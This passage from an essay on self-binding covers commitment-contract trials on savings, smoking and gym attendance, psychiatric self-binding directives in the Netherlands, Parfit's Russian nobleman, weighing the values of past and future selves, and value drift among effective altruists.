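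On Monday he could ask a friend to fine him on Wednesday if the form isn't done. On Tuesday the fine will still be a day away, so he will count only half of it, and it must be more than 2 to outweigh his reluctance of 1. But suppose he believes that his β is 0.55. He then expects the form to be worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 to him on Tuesday and a fine of 1 to count as 0.55, which would be just enough, so he agrees to a fine of 1. On Tuesday the fine counts as only 0.5 against a reluctance of 1, so he doesn't do the form and has to pay the fine.

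Someone who knew his β exactly would have set a fine slightly above 2 and filled in the form. Someone who thought he had no bias would have set no fine and lost only the refund. The contract harms someone in between, who understands himself fairly well. In this example, he believes his β is above 0.5 but below 0.6 and sets the smallest fine he thinks will work. If he believed it was above 0.6, he would expect to fill in the form without a fine.

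A sensible person might avoid a much larger fine, even if it seems safer, because he could fall ill or lose his income and then owe the fine for reasons unrelated to temptation. The economist Anett John makes this argument in an early version of *When Commitment Fails* (2015). In John's model, people who know they would need a large fine may therefore decide against a contract altogether, while people who underestimate their bias sign up because they think a small fine will be enough.

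### Savings accounts in the Philippines

In one of the first large trials, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, yet 28 per cent of the clients signed up. Most of those who did also paid for a locked savings box, and the bank kept the key.

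After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a group the bank left alone. This difference was about 81 per cent of what clients had in the bank beforehand, and the average includes people who turned the account down. But the estimate is imprecise and barely meets the loosest usual standard for statistical significance. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of the account, and the average gain over that group could easily be due to chance. Clients offered the account were also about six percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings by over a fifth, which is better evidence that the offer had an effect.

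The restriction probably helped some people, but many got nothing from it. Half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit. Of the 62 people who had chosen a target balance, six had reached it after a year, and the rest could not withdraw their deposits. Ashraf and colleagues called the effect on clients' welfare "ambiguous" for this reason.

The researchers also checked whether the people who needed the account were the ones who asked for it. In a survey before the offer, they asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Someone with present bias might take the 200 pesos in the first choice but wait for the 300 in the second. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, although this estimate is also imprecise. There was no clear difference among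 men.

John tested more directly whether people choose the right penalty in a trial with another bank on Mindanao. The 2018 version of *When Commitment Fails* reports that 913 people on low incomes each drew up a savings plan, and the bank offered half of them an account that made the plan binding. Those who accepted had to pay in a fixed sum every week or two, and if they defaulted, a penalty they had chosen themselves went to charity. About 27 per cent of those offered the account signed. By their goal dates, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than those offered no binding account. An account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one in the earlier trial, raised savings by 148 pesos.

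But 55 per cent of the people who signed defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters made no further deposits after opening the account, so they paid a penalty and saved hardly anything. The large average gain came from the minority who completed their plans.

Bad luck doesn't convincingly explain the defaults, because illness and lost work would have interrupted people at all stages, whereas most clients either stopped at once or finished. About 80 per cent had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John found that present-biased people who recognised their own temptations were less likely to sign, and less likely to default if they did. The measure of self-awareness is rough because it combines answers about money now and later with self-reported temptation. John also found some support for other explanations, such as over-optimism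 about income and quarrels over money at home. All these explanations imply that people misjudged what they would be able to do.

### A deposit against smoking

A savings contract can help only if the saver keeps finding money to deposit, while a smoker has to resist a craving. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers on Mindanao and had a bank offer 781 of them a contract. Smokers who signed it deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave the money to charity. Like disulfiram, the contract added a reason not to act on a craving without changing the craving itself.

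Only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed. On average they put about 550 pesos at risk, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. The most informative result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had any money at stake. Smokers offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those given only information about smoking and quitting, depending on what one assumes about people who did not take the test. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the comparison group passed, so the increase is large for such a cheap measure.

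It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the contract itself. Even the lowest estimate implies about 27 extra successes among the 781 people offered the contract, but only 21 of the 83 who signed passed the urine test at twelve months, and some of those would have quit anyway. The offer may have encouraged a few people who turned it down, a possibility Giné and colleagues mention, or chance may have inflated the estimate. A bank employee also visited most of those who signed every week to collect deposits, so embarrassment may have helped as well as money. Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts and Zinman advised it, but random assignment and urine tests left little room for those ties to bias the results.

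Two-thirds of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had staked an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. But smokers chose how much to deposit as they went along, and anyone who had already started smoking again had good reason to stop paying in, so the difference doesn't show that larger stakes would have helped more people quit.

Failing does not necessarily mean signing was a mistake. Several people reported spending less on cigarettes even though they hadn't quit, and a failed attempt may make a later one more likely to succeed. Still, most people who sign such contracts expect to keep them, and many do not. In John's table of results from other studies, only 20 per cent of people who bet money on losing weight won their bets, and 63 per cent of people who pledged never to go two weeks without visiting the gym kept their pledge.

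### Who asks to be bound

These failures would matter less if asking for commitment at least showed that someone had a self-control problem and knew it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does, using 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 they would get only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer never paid more, so the obvious reason to choose it was to push oneself to exercise. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64 per cent of members chose it, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16.

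The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, although people who pay for a gym have no obvious reason to want help staying away from it. Those who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less. Carrera and colleagues checked whether people had mixed up the two offers or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the pattern. They think many people find such offers hard to value and sometimes accept one by mistake.

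They also measured self-knowledge by asking how much members would give up for an extra dollar per visit. A member who expects to go to the gym eight times should value that offer at about $8. If she would give up more, she must value the extra visits that the dollar would encourage, which means that she wants to go more often than she expects to. On average, members valued an additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, so they realised that they would go less often than they wanted. But the members who showed this awareness most clearly were no more likely than others to take a contract.

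Most of them also underestimated the problem. Carrera and colleagues estimated the members' average β at 0.55, while the members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. A man with those numbers would expect to do the tax form without any fine, but then wouldn't do it. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go, those members' demand for the contracts to exercise more fell. Better self-knowledge seems to have made people more cautious about binding themselves, as John's model predicts.

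Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract went to the gym about three and a half more times than they otherwise would have. But Carrera and colleagues calculate that people who chose a contract were worse off on average, by the equivalent of about $8 to $19 depending on the threshold. Many missed the threshold and lost the $80, and others put off their visits until the end of the month and then crammed them in. These estimated losses depend on a particular model of what exercise is worth, and results from a month of gym visits may not apply to giving up heroin. The finding that people would bind themselves in either direction doesn't depend on that model, and it is more troubling for anyone who treats a request for commitment as proof of insight.

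### Commitment against flexibility

Even people who judged their own temptations perfectly would have a reason to hesitate before binding themselves, because a binding that blocks temptation usually also blocks a sensible response to new information. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the man's daughter will be ill on Tuesday, and that looking after her would raise the burden of doing the form from 6 to 14. Even on Monday he would agree that he should skip the form in that case, since 0.5 × (10 − 14) = −2. If he has made the form impossible to avoid, the arrangement is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 to him on Monday.

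A fine just above 2 is better. If his daughter is ill, he will leave the form and pay the fine, which costs him about 1 from Monday's point of view, so the arrangement is worth about 1.4. If his friend will waive the fine when a child is ill, it is worth 1.6. Being able to leave the form matters more when the future is more uncertain. If the chance of illness were one in two, the arrangement that left him no choice would be worth nothing, while the fine with a waiver would still be worth 1.

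Waivers require somebody to check the excuse. The bank in the trial by Ashraf and colleagues would release money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but it asked for a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. They are sensible, but they cover only changes that a client can document, and a client who had thought hard about her goal and no longer cared about it would have had no proof to give the bank.

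The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) modelled a person who will learn later how much she needs to spend, but who will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody can check whether she is spending out of need or temptation. As John summarises their result, the best contract sets a minimum that she must save in each period and lets her decide how much more to save as her circumstances change. The rule hurts her in a month when she really needs to spend more than it allows, but she accepts this because she could not otherwise tell such months apart from ordinary temptation. Their model assumes that she cannot break the rule, whereas most of the people who signed John's contract broke it.

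Looser bindings have also done better in more recent trials. *Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) compared two savings schemes for schoolchildren in Uganda. The strict scheme paid out savings as a voucher for school expenses, and the looser one paid cash. Children saved more in the looser scheme. When the programme also contacted their parents, these children spent more on school supplies and scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on tests, a small but useful gain. The vouchers brought no such improvement, and without the contact with parents, the cash brought no significant improvement in supplies or test scores either. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, the cash may have appealed to students who wanted some choice over their money, and the vouchers may have put them off saving.

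Laura Derksen and colleagues (2025) compared a hard commitment with a soft one in Malawi, where many men put off getting an HIV test. Some could stake a deposit on getting tested, and a substantial share of those who did lost their money. An ordinary clinic appointment also worked as a commitment device, without putting any money at risk.

### Personal rules

People often keep resolutions without a bank or a friend to fine them. A woman may decide never to drink on weekdays and keep to it for years. In *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that this can work because such a person treats each choice as a test case for later ones. If she drinks this Tuesday, she will have less reason to expect herself to refuse next Tuesday, which gives her more reason to refuse now.

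The man with the tax form could do the same if he faced a similar form every week and believed that he would do next week's only if he did this one. On Tuesday, this form is worth −1 to him, but next week's is worth +2 because its effort and refund both lie in the future. Together they are worth +1, so he fills in this week's form without needing a fine. Ainslie uses a slightly different discounting formula, the one the dentist's patient followed, but the reasoning is the same.

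Experiments give this some support. In studies that Ainslie cites, people chose repeatedly between a small reward soon and a larger one later. They chose the larger reward more often when the researchers pointed out that their current choice might predict their later ones. They did so even more often when their first choice bound them for the whole series, so a personal rule seems to be a weaker substitute for outside enforcement.

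Personal rules can fail because the person who is tempted also decides what counts as breaking them. If the man convinces himself that this Tuesday is special, skipping the form no longer puts next week's at risk, and he is back to −1. Some exceptions are reasonable, and a personal rule, unlike a locked account, can allow them. But he will invent the most exceptions on the days when he least wants to do the form. Knowing this, he may become so strict that he refuses even a sensible exception in case it counts as a lapse.

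Rules can also collapse all at once. If a recovering alcoholic's confidence rests on an unbroken record, one drink gives her evidence that she cannot stay sober, and she then has less to lose from the next. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank punch that either did or did not contain alcohol. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt a craving, but the alcohol itself did not cause one. He thinks this is why Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time. Breaking a one-day promise damages a member's confidence less, and she can make the promise again the next morning.

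### What happens when a contract ends

These contracts last for weeks or months, and people can judge them once the restriction ends. In the trial by Ashraf and colleagues, 110 accounts with a target date had matured by the end of the year, and 109 of the clients left their savings in the account. Some had only the opening deposit and may not have bothered to collect it. The six clients who reached a target balance provide more persuasive evidence. All of them moved the money into another restricted account, although some had saved enough to earn more interest elsewhere. They knew what the restriction was like and could have refused it, so their choice is better evidence than the satisfaction of someone who cannot leave.

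The bank in John's study offered clients who had signed up for the penalty account a second round, which they were free to decline. Their responses supported the view that many had taken the account by mistake the first time. Those clients had lost about a day's wage finding this out.

Of the 29 people who passed the smoking contract's test at six months, 15 did not pass at twelve. Giné and colleagues interviewed one woman who worked in a bar where customers constantly offered her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at risk and stayed off cigarettes for a year, but then relapsed. She was not sure she would sign up again even for six months, although her relapse could be taken as an argument for a permanent contract.

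A person's wish to be bound is therefore only weak evidence that the binding will help her. She may have misjudged the strength of her temptation or the size of the penalty she needs, or she may have accepted the offer without working out what it was worth. A contract that ends limits the harm from such mistakes and lets her use what she has learned when deciding whether to sign another. Someone who asked for a permanent edit to her motives would be making a harder forecast than any of these savers and smokers, and she would need much better evidence than the strength of her wish.

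## Psychiatric directives and Parfit's Russian nobleman

People with severe episodic mental illness sometimes ask doctors, while they are well, to detain and medicate them during a future episode, even if they are refusing treatment by then. Honoring such a request can require physical force, unlike holding someone to a locked savings account. Doctors who agree to this need a reason for letting the earlier decision overrule the later one. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the same problem with an imaginary Russian nobleman who expects to lose his political ideals. The nobleman is not ill, so a reason that justifies holding a patient to her earlier decision may not apply to him.

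### How a psychiatric directive works

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, take an example from the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy. Lucy is a professor of microbiology who has schizophrenia. Medication keeps her well, with few side effects, but every so often she decides she has been well so long that she no longer needs it. When she stops taking it, she becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and hears voices. She disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to hospital. Doctors stabilise her, she goes back to work, and eventually it all happens again.

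Standing and Lawlor call the early part of this decline "spiralling". Treatment at that point might prevent a relapse, but doctors usually cannot treat Lucy against her will until she poses a serious danger or can no longer make her own decisions. The ethicist Matthé Scholten told Ruhr University Bochum (2023) that people have often done social or financial damage before they reach the legal threshold, and that they regret it afterwards. Someone in a manic episode, for example, may spend a lot of money without putting anyone's health at risk.

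A self-binding directive is a Ulysses contract for this situation. Lucy writes it with her clinicians while she is well, instructing them to treat her when particular warning signs appear, whatever she says at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with explicit rules for these directives. It introduced the rules in 2008 and revised them in 2020. A patient must be at least sixteen to make a directive. She and her clinician write down which signs should trigger treatment, what treatment she accepts, how long it may last and when it must stop. They also name someone to contact and state how long the directive is valid. An independent doctor must confirm that she is capable of making the decision.

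When the signs appear, the clinician still cannot begin treatment until a second, independent psychiatrist has examined the patient and a judge has authorised the treatment. Nauta and Meynen (2025) explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that the patient must have a mental disorder that creates a risk of serious harm, and the treatment must be proportionate, likely to work and a last resort. The law also generally requires doctors to respect a competent refusal, unless the patient's life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to other people.

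Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that Lucy could change or withdraw a Dutch directive only by repeating the procedure she used to make it. She would have to show again that she was capable of deciding. This is a neat answer to the problem of release, because Lucy can free herself whenever she is well. By contrast, Coleridge could talk his way past the man he had hired, and a nun needs a superior's approval however clear-headed she is.

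German law lets people revoke a directive without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense there, because Germans can use directives to refuse treatment even if the refusal is dangerous. A German patient who revokes her refusal on impulse will receive care she once rejected, whereas Lucy would lose care she had asked for if she could revoke her directive on impulse.

Authorisation under the Dutch safeguards can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries. By then, a patient may have had the relapse she wanted to prevent. A draft amendment, which the government sent to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, for advice in May 2025, would let a clinician start temporary treatment before the judge has ruled. But the version on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation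 website, also requires the patient to meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory care. If clinicians and judges read those criteria strictly, Lucy would have to come close to a crisis before her directive could help her.

### What people with bipolar disorder want

The largest survey on the subject was of people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania, depression or both. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 with the diagnosis completed it. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 77 per cent thought it was a good idea for a person's care plan to stand even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Another 10 per cent did not, and almost all the rest were neutral.

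Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the list replied, and most of them were well-educated white British women. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged people to agree. The 77 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what people with the disorder want as a whole.

The reasons people gave are more useful. Of the 463 supporters who explained themselves clearly, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". They had been through this themselves, often more than once, and about a third of them had been hospitalised against their will.

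Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt it moved life forward in ways that would be impossible in hospital. This person did not want a directive covering mania as well as depression, but expected a psychiatrist to press for one. Another had a controlling family and found the idea of being "committed to it forever" daunting.

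Gergel and colleagues also noticed that most respondents on both sides assumed a directive would apply only once they had lost the capacity to decide. Respondents described a distinct shift in their thinking, and few worried that doctors might step in too early. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people want doctors to overrule a refusal that illness has made incompetent, but much weaker evidence about whether they want doctors to overrule a competent one.

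Evidence from people with directives is scarce because very few Dutch patients have written one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven who had, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said she never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit her without a directive. A psychologist recalled another patient whose time in hospital could double if she started medication late. Some interviewees thought directives even reduced compulsion, because reminding a patient what she had written could persuade her to accept treatment voluntarily.

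These reports are encouraging, but they come from a handful of patients whom the researchers found through professionals with experience of directives. People whose directives had gone badly may have been less likely to hear about the study or to volunteer. The gap between enthusiasm and take-up resembles the one for covenant marriage. In the Dutch case, the paperwork and many clinicians' limited knowledge of directives probably explain much of it.

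### Overruling a competent refusal

If Lucy has lost the capacity to decide, somebody else must decide for her, and her own earlier instructions are an obvious guide. The hard case is when she is spiralling but still passes the usual test of competence, which requires her to understand and remember the relevant information, reason about it and communicate her decision. Normally a competent adult can refuse treatment for any reason or none.

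Standing and Lawlor point out that Ulysses might have passed this test at the mast. He could have said he knew that everyone who had sailed to the Sirens had died, but that this proved only that the attempt was very risky, and that he could think of no better death. Few people would conclude that the crew should have untied him. A person can reason fluently from premises that come from a spell or an illness.

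They offer a cumulative case of four arguments for honouring the directive. The most direct is that competence comes in degrees, so Lucy may pass the test today and still reason less well than when she wrote the directive. But nearly everyone's competence varies. A surgeon thinks more clearly after a night's sleep than at the end of a double shift, yet nobody believes her rested self may cancel whatever her tired self competently decides.

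Standing and Lawlor suggest, alternatively, that a directive could raise the level of competence Lucy needs in order to refuse. This is more promising, because people can reasonably set a higher standard for themselves, as a company might require two signatures on a large cheque. But the higher standard applies to Lucy today only if the woman who set it had the authority to do so, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

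They also argue that the interference is temporary. If a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and cannot hear a warning, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let go. Doctors may likewise treat Lucy until they are confident that she isn't relapsing, after which she can tear up the directive. The comparison is fair in that both interventions are temporary, but weeks of detention and forced medication are much worse than being briefly held back, and Lucy cannot get those weeks back if her refusal turns out to have been a considered one.

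Standing and Lawlor also argue that a doctor who ignores a directive may be guilty of neglect. They accept that harming someone is usually worse than failing to prevent harm, so forced treatment might seem worse than doing nothing. But Lucy is vulnerable and asked for help because she saw this coming, and the doctor has a duty of care. They concede that this argument only leaves the two wrongs evenly balanced. They favor treatment because they think a relapse would damage the things that matter most to her and would probably lead to a longer loss of freedom.

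A patient may still have changed her mind for good reasons. Standing and Lawlor compare two versions of a case about a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains why. In the other, he first mentions his change of mind after the police have picked him up and a friend has reported that he has stopped taking his medication. Someone who is becoming unwell tends to act on impulse, so calmly cancelling the directive at an appointment some weeks before a crisis is good evidence that the change of mind is real.

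Not making an appointment is weaker evidence. People put off paperwork, and one opponent in the bipolar survey worried about changing their mind and never getting round to updating the plan. Regular reviews and an expiry date would help, so that a forgotten directive would lapse. Spellecy's test would also help. He thinks doctors should ask whether a patient has rationally reconsidered her plan, not whether they agree with her conclusion.

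Standing and Lawlor would also allow a directive only from a patient who has relapsed before, and only for treatment that she has already tried and found effective. This excludes people who fear a first relapse, which seems harsh. But it means Lucy is predicting something she has already been through, unlike the savers and gym members who misjudged what they would do. Her directive would apply only when the distrust returned, so she could still give up her medication while she is well.

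### Whose values the directive expresses

Many defenders of these directives argue that a patient who plans for her illness governs herself during it, instead of letting the illness or her doctors determine what happens to her. But Lucy is also trying to govern herself when she refuses treatment, so Strotz's question about the man who wanted to revoke his trust applies here too.

Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, argue that the ideal behind a directive should be authenticity, not self-control. A directive lets the concerns that make a person who she is keep guiding her life when illness has cut her off from them. This gives a reason to prefer Lucy's earlier decision to her later one, because the earlier decision protects her work and friendships, which are central to her life.

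Justifying a directive by authenticity, rather than by self-control, carries a danger. Once doctors are allowed to ask which concerns are really Lucy's, they may come to think they know better than she does. They could then treat her in the name of her true self even if she had never written a directive. Families and churches have often claimed to know what somebody truly wanted.

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes a principle that avoids much of this danger. A person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will is "a better expression of the values that remain attributable to her" than her later will is. The principle is about authenticity, but it compares two decisions she made herself, so a doctor cannot substitute a third.

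The principle also favors the later person in an important respect, because the values that count are the ones she has when the doctors act. If her earlier decision prevails, that is because it reflects those values better than her refusal does, not because it came first or because she was wiser then. The principle sets only a necessary condition, so a directive could meet it and still be wrong to enforce if the treatment were brutal or unlikely to work.

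Lucy's directive probably passes. Suppose she refuses medication because she thinks her colleagues are poisoning her. She still cares about her research and about being able to trust people, but she has acquired a false belief and is protecting herself because of it. Her earlier decision takes account of the same concerns without the delusion.

Mania is more difficult, because it can change what attracts a person as well as what she believes. A man who normally worries about his children's future may, for two weeks, care only about a business scheme. The best evidence that he still has his concern for them is that it has returned after every previous episode. His approval afterwards is also evidence, as the unwilling addict's would be, because he held the same standards before the episode began. This is so even though he both writes the directive and judges the results when he is well, so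 the views he holds while manic are never considered.

The survey respondent who valued mania did so when well, so a directive against it would express the psychiatrist's values rather than the patient's and would not satisfy the principle. A directive covering only severe depression still might.

### Parfit's nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who remains as a "corrupted later self", not as the husband she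 made the promise to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit's reading depends on his account of what makes someone the same person over time. He had argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that a person's identity consists in psychological and physical continuity, not in some further fact. Memories, intentions and character traits connect a man of fifty to the boy he was, and these connections can be more or less numerous. When few remain, Parfit thought, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, and the later self may be less bound by the earlier one's promises.

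This view seems to leave the nobleman's wife with no way to be released from her promise. Only the person who receives a promise can release someone from it. She made hers to the young socialist, and on this view he is gone, much as if he had died, so the middle-aged man asking her to consent cannot release her.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the later self is too separate to release the wife from her promise, he also seems too separate for the young man to bind. Parfit agreed that nobody can bind someone else by his own promise. Yet the young nobleman signs away an inheritance that only his later self will receive. Parfit's result therefore requires the two selves to be different people when the husband asks for release but the same person when he loses the land.

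Over twenty years the wife may have changed as much as he has, in which case the woman who promised no longer exists either, and nobody has a promise to keep. Beck adds that if losing his ideals really is like dying, then she is a widow and no longer counts as the wife whose consent the document requires.

Beck's most persuasive objection is that the wife made her promise to the whole man, who has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, habits and projects. If she is still enough like her earlier self to be partly bound by the promise, he may be enough like his to release her from it. A defender of Parfit could reply that the husband's ideals mattered more to him than the rest, but the young man made that judgment himself, in advance, and it suited him to make it.

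The case also appeals to readers partly because of the nobleman's cause. In a reversed version, a young conservative expects to inherit the same estates and fears that books and clever friends will turn him into a socialist. He makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. At forty he is a convinced socialist, and she refuses to let him give it away, out of loyalty to the man she married. The two cases have the same structure, but many readers who admired the first wife will think the second is helping to trap her husband.

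### One continuing agent

Other philosophers reject the division into selves, at least as a guide to action. Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents, whatever the facts about their psychology. A person has only one body, so she has to settle conflicts among her motives before she can act. Most of what she chooses, such as a career or a friendship, also takes years, so choosing it already means identifying with the person who will carry it out.

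This supports the ordinary view that a man's promises can still bind him twenty years later. But it also implies that the middle-aged husband is the person who received his wife's promise, and so can release her from it. The young man is inconsistent because he identifies with his future self enough to give away that self's property, but not enough to respect his wishes.

Courts also mostly treat people as continuing agents. Matsumura notes in *Binding Future Selves* that they normally regard the person who made an agreement as the same person they are enforcing it against, even if she has changed her mind. They have made exceptions for some agreements between intimates, on the ground that the later self deserves protection from the earlier one's choices. In 2000, for instance, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let a woman use frozen embryos against her former husband's wishes,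 although he had signed forms agreeing that she could have them if they separated. The judges thought nobody should become a parent because of a decision he no longer stood by.

Even someone who thinks in terms of separate selves need not side with the young man. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a future self has a "right to an open present", a claim to live by her own principles once she is the present self. The present self should also avoid choices that would destroy her ability to live by any principles. Giving away the estates would not do that, since the nobleman could presumably still earn a living, but it would settle the biggest decision of his middle age by principles he no longer holds.

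### Weighing past, present and future values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew offers a way to make such decisions without letting any one self decide. He treats a person whose values change as something like a group whose members disagree. To decide what to do now, she scores each option by the values of her past, present and future selves, then takes a weighted average of the scores.

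Suppose the young socialist rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the middle-aged landowner rates giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. If *w* is the weight of the young man's values, and 1 − *w* the weight of the older man's, the two options are worth

giving: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*)

keeping: 0*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, giving the land away scores 6 and keeping it scores 4, so the land should go to the peasants. If the young man's weight, *w*, falls to 0.25, giving the land away scores 4 and keeping it scores 6. The two options score equally when *w* is 0.375.

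The hard part is choosing the weights. If every year of adult life counts equally and the socialism lasts five years out of thirty-five, the young man's weight is about 0.14 and he loses. If connectedness matters, each self gives more weight to selves that resemble it, so the young man and the older man will use different weights and disagree again. Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim on us because we have benefited from their sacrifices. A woman's younger self who worked nights to pay for her training could have such a claim, but the nobleman's younger self seems to have given up nothing for the older man's benefit.

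The scores are also hard to compare. The young man is passionate and may score everything a 10, while the landowner's opinions have become moderate. Pettigrew discusses this problem at length, and it has no simple solution. Weighing is still useful because it treats the values of both selves as relevant and suggests compromises, such as giving away half the land. A promise never to consent, by contrast, gives all the weight to one self for the rest of the man's life.

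### Franklin-Hall's principle and the nobleman

Franklin-Hall's principle gives authority to whichever decision better expresses the values the husband has when he asks for release, so it doesn't need weights. In Parfit's story, the husband has lost his socialist ideals by then. He isn't deluded or drunk, and he isn't going through an episode after which his old values would return. His wish to keep the land expresses his present values better than the old document does, so under this principle the document has no authority over him.

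This puts the nobleman on the opposite side of the line from Lucy, because he has lost the concerns behind his earlier decision and she still has hers. She can also expect to recover within weeks and can then cancel the directive if she disagrees with it. The nobleman's wife, by contrast, promised never to release him, however calmly or often he asks.

The verdict would change if the husband still believed that the land belongs by right to the people who work it, but had grown used to good wine and a warm house. He would then be like the dentist's patient, who knows what he should do but would rather not do it today. His earlier decision would express a conviction he still held, and his wife could fairly hold him to it. She might find it difficult to tell this husband from one who had really changed his mind, because a man who wants to keep his estates has a strong motive to convince himself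 that he no longer believes in land reform.

A serious objection to the principle is that it seems to reward corruption that is thorough enough. A husband who keeps his ideals but loses the will to act on them must give up the land, while one whose comforts have destroyed his ideals may keep it. One reply is that whether a value is really his depends partly on how he came to hold it. If he read widely, visited villages where redistribution had gone badly, and changed his mind as a result, the new view is plainly his own. This is less clear if wealth wore away the old view without his thinking about it. But most people acquire most of their values without much thought, and the young man may well have acquired his socialism that way too. A test strict enough to disqualify the landowner's new values might therefore also disqualify the young man's.

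The wife may also have good reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with her husband's earlier will. She may think that the peasants are entitled to the land, or they may have turned down other work because they expected to receive it. Either would be a reason to give the land away even if he had never been a socialist. The principle also does not cast doubt on ordinary gifts. If the young man had already owned the estates, he could have given them away immediately, and his later regret would not have entitled him to take them back.

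### Value drift among effective altruists

Some young effective altruists share the nobleman's worry today. Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many decide in their twenties to give away a large part of what they earn. They call the gradual loss of that commitment "value drift". In 2018 Joey Savoie, who helps start new charities, published an informal count of a few dozen people he had known in the movement about five years earlier. A large share had drifted away. A count of one person's acquaintances cannot establish a general rate, but this one alarmed people who planned to do most of their giving later in life.

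If they expect to care less at forty, they have a reason to bind themselves now. They can take a public pledge, surround themselves with friends who share their aims, or put money into a fund that can only go to charity. Darius Meissner recommended several such measures in the same year and distinguished value drift from what he called lifestyle drift. Someone whose lifestyle drifts still thinks she ought to give, but she has taken on a mortgage and expensive habits that leave her little to give.

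Under Franklin-Hall's principle, failing to act on one's values is very different from changing them. A woman who still wants to help strangers but keeps spending her bonus first has the same problem as the savers in Mindanao, and a binding would express what she cares about. If another woman has concluded that she owes more to her children than she used to think, her earlier will no longer represents what she cares about. Calling both cases "drift" makes it too easy to justify binding the second woman with arguments that apply only to the first.

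The word also implies a change for the worse, but critics reply that the later self may know more. A student of twenty-one has usually never raised a child, looked after a dying parent or seen a promising charity fail. People also learn about ethics, and effective altruists in particular tend to think that much about it remains uncertain. Anyone who expects to learn should be reluctant to let her present views override her later ones.

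This is a good reply, but her knowledge isn't all that changes. At forty she will also have more to lose by giving, and she may mistake self-interest for better judgment. One useful test is whether her reasons for the change would have persuaded her at twenty-one. Evidence that her favourite charity does harm would have, and a better understanding of what children need might have, but learning that she enjoys flying business class would not. Rabbi Akiva used a similar test for vows.

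People can also bind themselves while leaving room to learn. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income until they retire. The pledge is not legally enforceable, and members choose the organisations they think will do the most good. It originally covered only help for people in developing countries, but the organisation widened it in 2014 because many supporters had come to think that other causes might be even more important. Members who were persuaded could change where they gave and still keep the pledge. A donor who had irrevocably committed a lifetime's giving to one charity in 2009 could not have redirected the money.

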